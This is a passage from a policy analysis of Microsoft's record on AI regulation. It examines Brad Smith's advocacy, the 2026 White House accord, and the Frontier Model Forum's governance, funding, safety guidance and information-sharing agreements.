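These statements show that Smith has repeatedly supported binding rules, but they don't show that he campaigned steadily for the particular regime on Microsoft's list. His strongest appeals came in 2023 and 2026, when public concern about AI was high.

### The 2026 accord that Microsoft did not sign

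In the October interview Smith also said that voluntary pledges such as a recent White House accord were a good step but no longer enough. He meant the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which is separate from the 2023 commitments. President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, signed it with the leaders of six companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

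Nadella attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text of the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and have an independent outside auditor assess them. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties or timetable, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

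Microsoft already has rough equivalents for much of this, since its frontier framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. The outside auditor would be a larger change, because the framework doesn't assign anyone outside Microsoft to audit its controls as a whole. Microsoft may have stayed out of the accord because Smith prefers binding law, because it was reluctant to accept that audit, or because it disagreed with the text, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted. Whatever the reason, it is odd that Smith called the accord a good but insufficient step when Microsoft had not joined it.

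Critics of the accord made a similar point about its limits. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Smith is closer to these critics than to the accord's signatories on the need for law.

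### Commercial interest

A company that asks for regulation invites suspicion about its motives. The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asks whether Microsoft is being noble or "quietly building a moat", a barrier to competitors. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, describes a wider debate about AI companies that have called for a slowdown. Their executives might want rules that preserve their lead, or hope to avoid a harsher government response. Smith asked for safety rules rather than a slowdown, but the same suspicion applies.

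It applies most strongly to the 2023 licensing plan. Microsoft owns one of the few cloud businesses large enough to host frontier training, and it could afford the security and paperwork that a data-centre licence would require. Smaller cloud companies might not be able to, which would leave developers with fewer places to train, including Microsoft. Developers who publish their model weights for anyone to download would also struggle, because they cannot monitor every user.

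Microsoft partly answers these worries by saying that the aim is to regulate only the few models at the frontier, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". Microsoft would also need licences itself, as a data-centre operator and possibly as a developer. This answers the worry about small developers better than the worry about small cloud companies, which would need a licence to host any model above the threshold.

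Microsoft's interest in government sign-off is less clear. The rule would first affect the developers with the strongest models, and Microsoft's products have relied heavily on models from OpenAI, so a delay would sometimes hold back a competitor and sometimes a supplier. Smith said that progress without enough safety was bad for the industry as well as for the public. In Dublin, two days after the interview's release, he said that people need to have confidence in safety standards. Microsoft has a stake in that confidence because it sells AI to governments and large businesses.

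Smith wants Britain to lead on global rules because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. The institute has access to models before release only through voluntary agreements, so it would need new legal powers to approve models. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Smith said so when he interviewed Sunak in 2026 on Microsoft's podcast *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*. Sunak's role at Microsoft does not make Smith wrong about the institute's technical skill, which other experts could judge.

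## The Frontier Model Forum and what it has done

Microsoft listed the planned forum second among its own commitments, in a document dated a week before the launch. It wrote that the forum would recommend standards for evaluating AI systems and reducing large-scale risks, and that these standards would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". The four founding companies would also update the White House on their progress at the end of 2023.

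No public record shows that the companies delivered this update. In the Forum's *Year in Review*, dated 21 December 2023, executive director Chris Meserole described workstreams that were just starting and plans for 2024, but didn't mention the White House or any standard ready to recommend. The companies may have sent the update privately, since they had promised it to the White House and not to the public. But Meserole had started only in October, so there was probably little progress to report.

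### What the founders announced

In the launch text that Anthropic and the other founders published on 26 July 2023, the Forum had four aims:

- advance safety research and make independent, standardised evaluations possible
- identify best practices and help the public understand the technology
- share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer

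The fourth aim repeats the last of the shared commitments almost word for word. The Forum later dropped this aim, which was probably sensible because competitors can work on cancer detection without a joint safety body. Its mission now covers best practices, safety science and information sharing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

To join at launch, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. Taken literally, the launch definition of a frontier model excluded every product already on the market, so no company could use one to meet the first condition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a company can trail the leader by up to a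 year and still qualify. Members also now need the resources to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale, a wording that suits Microsoft as a distributor of OpenAI's models.

The founders also promised an advisory board, a charter and a public library of evaluations.

### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum's operating board has one representative from each member. Microsoft's is Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). She was one of the five colleagues Smith thanked in his July 2023 post. Smith spoke for Microsoft at the Forum's launch, but no known document shows that he has had a part in running it. Crampton's job is unusual on the board, since at least four of the other five members work in policy or public affairs.

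No outsiders sit on the Forum's board. An advisory board was supposed to bring them in, and the founders said they would set it up within months. In December 2023 Meserole said he would announce its members the next year. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board "will" inform its work. The current version doesn't mention one, and neither does the annual report. The Forum appears to have given up on the advisory board without explaining why. This is the most important of its unkept promises, because the advisory board would have given people outside the companies a permanent voice.

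The charter is harder to judge because the founders promised to establish one but not to publish it, and none appears on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell how the board makes decisions or whether it could expel a member that behaved recklessly.

Member fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about $500,000 per member if the six companies paid equal shares. By comparison, Microsoft alone pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the national research pilot. The Forum can afford to bring the companies' experts together and write up what they agree on, but not to run a large testing programme of its own.

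Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum had announced no further members by July 2026, although Meserole had hoped in 2023 to welcome more frontier developers. Elon Musk's xAI, which signed the 2026 White House accord, is not a member.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's most concrete achievement is the research it has helped fund. The four founding companies and a group of philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum now puts the fund's size at $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The annual report lists the donors but not their individual contributions, so Microsoft's share is unknown.

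One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions combining text and images. They test whether a model can help a researcher work out why a virus experiment is going wrong. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might lack this practical knowledge, so a high score is a warning sign. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on threats from bacteria. It had not released them at the end of 2025, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

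When the founders announced the fund, they called it an important part of keeping their White House promise on outside reporting of vulnerabilities. That overstates the connection, because they had promised to reward people who find flaws in the companies' systems, and a grant for a general virology test does that only indirectly.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until June 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so a body that the companies pay for and oversee now chooses research meant to test their models, though there is no sign that the companies sought this control. At most about $2.8 million remains after the two rounds, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects addressing urgent bottlenecks.

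### Guidance and standards

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. A brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Another, from May 2025, discusses how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The technical reports cover topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using third-party assessors.

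This is useful work, but it falls short of the standards that Microsoft described in 2023. Many of the titles include "preliminary", "early" or "emerging". The Forum describes its 2024 security brief, for example, as a baseline for understanding how companies currently approach the problem. A description of current practice doesn't give an outside auditor definite requirements to hold a company to.

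The closest thing to a standard came later in 2026, with the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It gives developers a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The rating combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, a basic requirement for a standard that third parties can apply. Crampton said the framework "lays important groundwork". It is a first version, open for public comment until 21 December 2026, and it rates jailbreaks without specifying how well a model must resist them before release.

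The public library of evaluations never appeared, although the founders had said it would be a strong initial focus. The Forum has published taxonomies of evaluations but no collection of the tests themselves. There are good reasons to keep some tests private, since detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker and developers could train their models on the answers. But those reasons don't apply to every safety test, and the founders could have foreseen them in 2023.

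### Sharing information about risks

In March 2025, 20 months after the launch, the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously

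This kind of sharing can help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures or examples, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies share their worst problems or only the less embarrassing ones. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish how many reports members share and how quickly they act on them.

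The agreement also leaves governments out, although the founders promised at the launch to create secure ways to share information among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Point 7 on Microsoft's list likewise described an exchange between the private and public sectors, so Microsoft can't fulfil it through this agreement alone. The Forum says it will build further channels "as needed" and plans to include other frontier AI companies first.

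### The risk of lax rules

At the launch, critics worried that an industry body could steer governments toward lax rules. Governments often lack technical expertise and may adopt whatever standards the industry has written. The reply was that governments need the companies' knowledge and that policymakers must guard against undue influence. This is reasonable, but it relies on officials to resist that influence when they may know less than the people advising them.

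The Forum says it does not lobby, but it has submitted five public comments to US government bodies, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. US lobbying law generally exempts testimony and answers to public requests for comment, so the Forum may influence policy without lobbying in the legal sense. These contributions are public, so critics can respond to them.

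A less obvious danger is that best practices drawn mainly from the members' own work will rarely require much more of them than they already do. A regulator that copied those practices into law would make the industry's existing habits the legal standard. The missing advisory board makes this worse, because outside experts could have pushed for stricter practices. The Forum does consult some outside experts, including on biosafety, but they have no say in its decisions.

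### Why its members scored highest

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores on the shared commitments. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 74.4% for them and 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Part of this gap is circular, because membership itself could earn points on two of the 30 indicators. One asks whether a company shares information with other companies, and the other whether it belongs to a body that shares information about risks. Nine companies met the first and seven met the second. Suppose that all six members earned both points, which makes the effect of removing them as large as possible:

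| | Members' mean | Non-members' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 74.4% | 40.7% | 33.7 points |
| Without the two indicators | 72.6% | 42.1% | 30.5 points |

The gap shrinks by only about three percentage points. But the scores for sharing information about risks seem too high, since the scorers stopped collecting evidence three months before the members signed their agreement.

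The remaining gap does not show that the Forum changed any company's conduct. To join, a company must demonstrate a record of safety through documents, review processes and research. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their public documents, so a company that meets the entry requirements is likely to score well even if it learns nothing as a member.

The members also differ from the other companies in ways unrelated to the Forum. They are mostly large developers of general-purpose models, while some of the others barely develop models and had little chance of earning points for protecting model weights. All but one of the companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 are now members, so the study's finding that early signatories scored higher is largely about the same six companies. The exception, Inflection, scored 36.7%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired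 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff in March 2024.

The timing also makes a large effect less likely. By the end of 2024 the Forum had published eight issue briefs and none of its technical reports. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months, and they had the lowest scores of the six. Their low scores would be consistent with a benefit that grows over time, but they might have scored the same without joining. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so there are no earlier scores for comparison.

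If the Forum influenced Microsoft, it most likely influenced the frontier framework that the company published in February 2025, three months after the Forum issued a brief on the components of such frameworks. But as the Forum noted, the separate pledge of May 2024 had already committed every member to publishing a framework by then. The Forum could have affected the quality of Microsoft's framework, but it probably wasn't the reason Microsoft published one.

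### Suleyman's call for coordination

In September 2026 Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft AI, called on the leading labs to work together on safety. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) quotes him as saying that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". The interview came amid alarm over AI agents that had hacked online platforms, and on the day Microsoft released a code of conduct for developing its models. Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any coming safety pact between the labs.

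Suleyman was still asking for this three years after Microsoft helped found the Forum to promote cooperation on safety, possibly because he wanted something it does not provide. Its members tell one another about dangerous capabilities in confidence, while he wanted companies to inform outsiders. He also said that the labs had talked for years about placing independent evaluators inside companies, but had not yet identified a neutral third party or defined what the evaluators would do. The Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments evidently did not settle these questions.

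Competition law limits what the Forum could do about the pace of development. Herrera notes that AI executives have suggested a coordinated slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaching antitrust law. The Forum has legal safeguards for exchanging information about threats, but competitors would find it much harder to justify an agreement to delay their products.

Later that month, news emerged that three of the Forum's four founders were planning another organisation. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. It would be based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside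 auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

This closely matches point 2 of Microsoft's 2023 list. The three companies apparently don't expect the Forum to fill this role, perhaps because it only issues guidance. FINRA can fine firms and expel them from the industry, though the plan reportedly leaves the new body's enforcement powers undecided. Microsoft is not one of the three companies, and unless it joins later, the Forum's other founders could move the work on standards to a body that doesn't include it.
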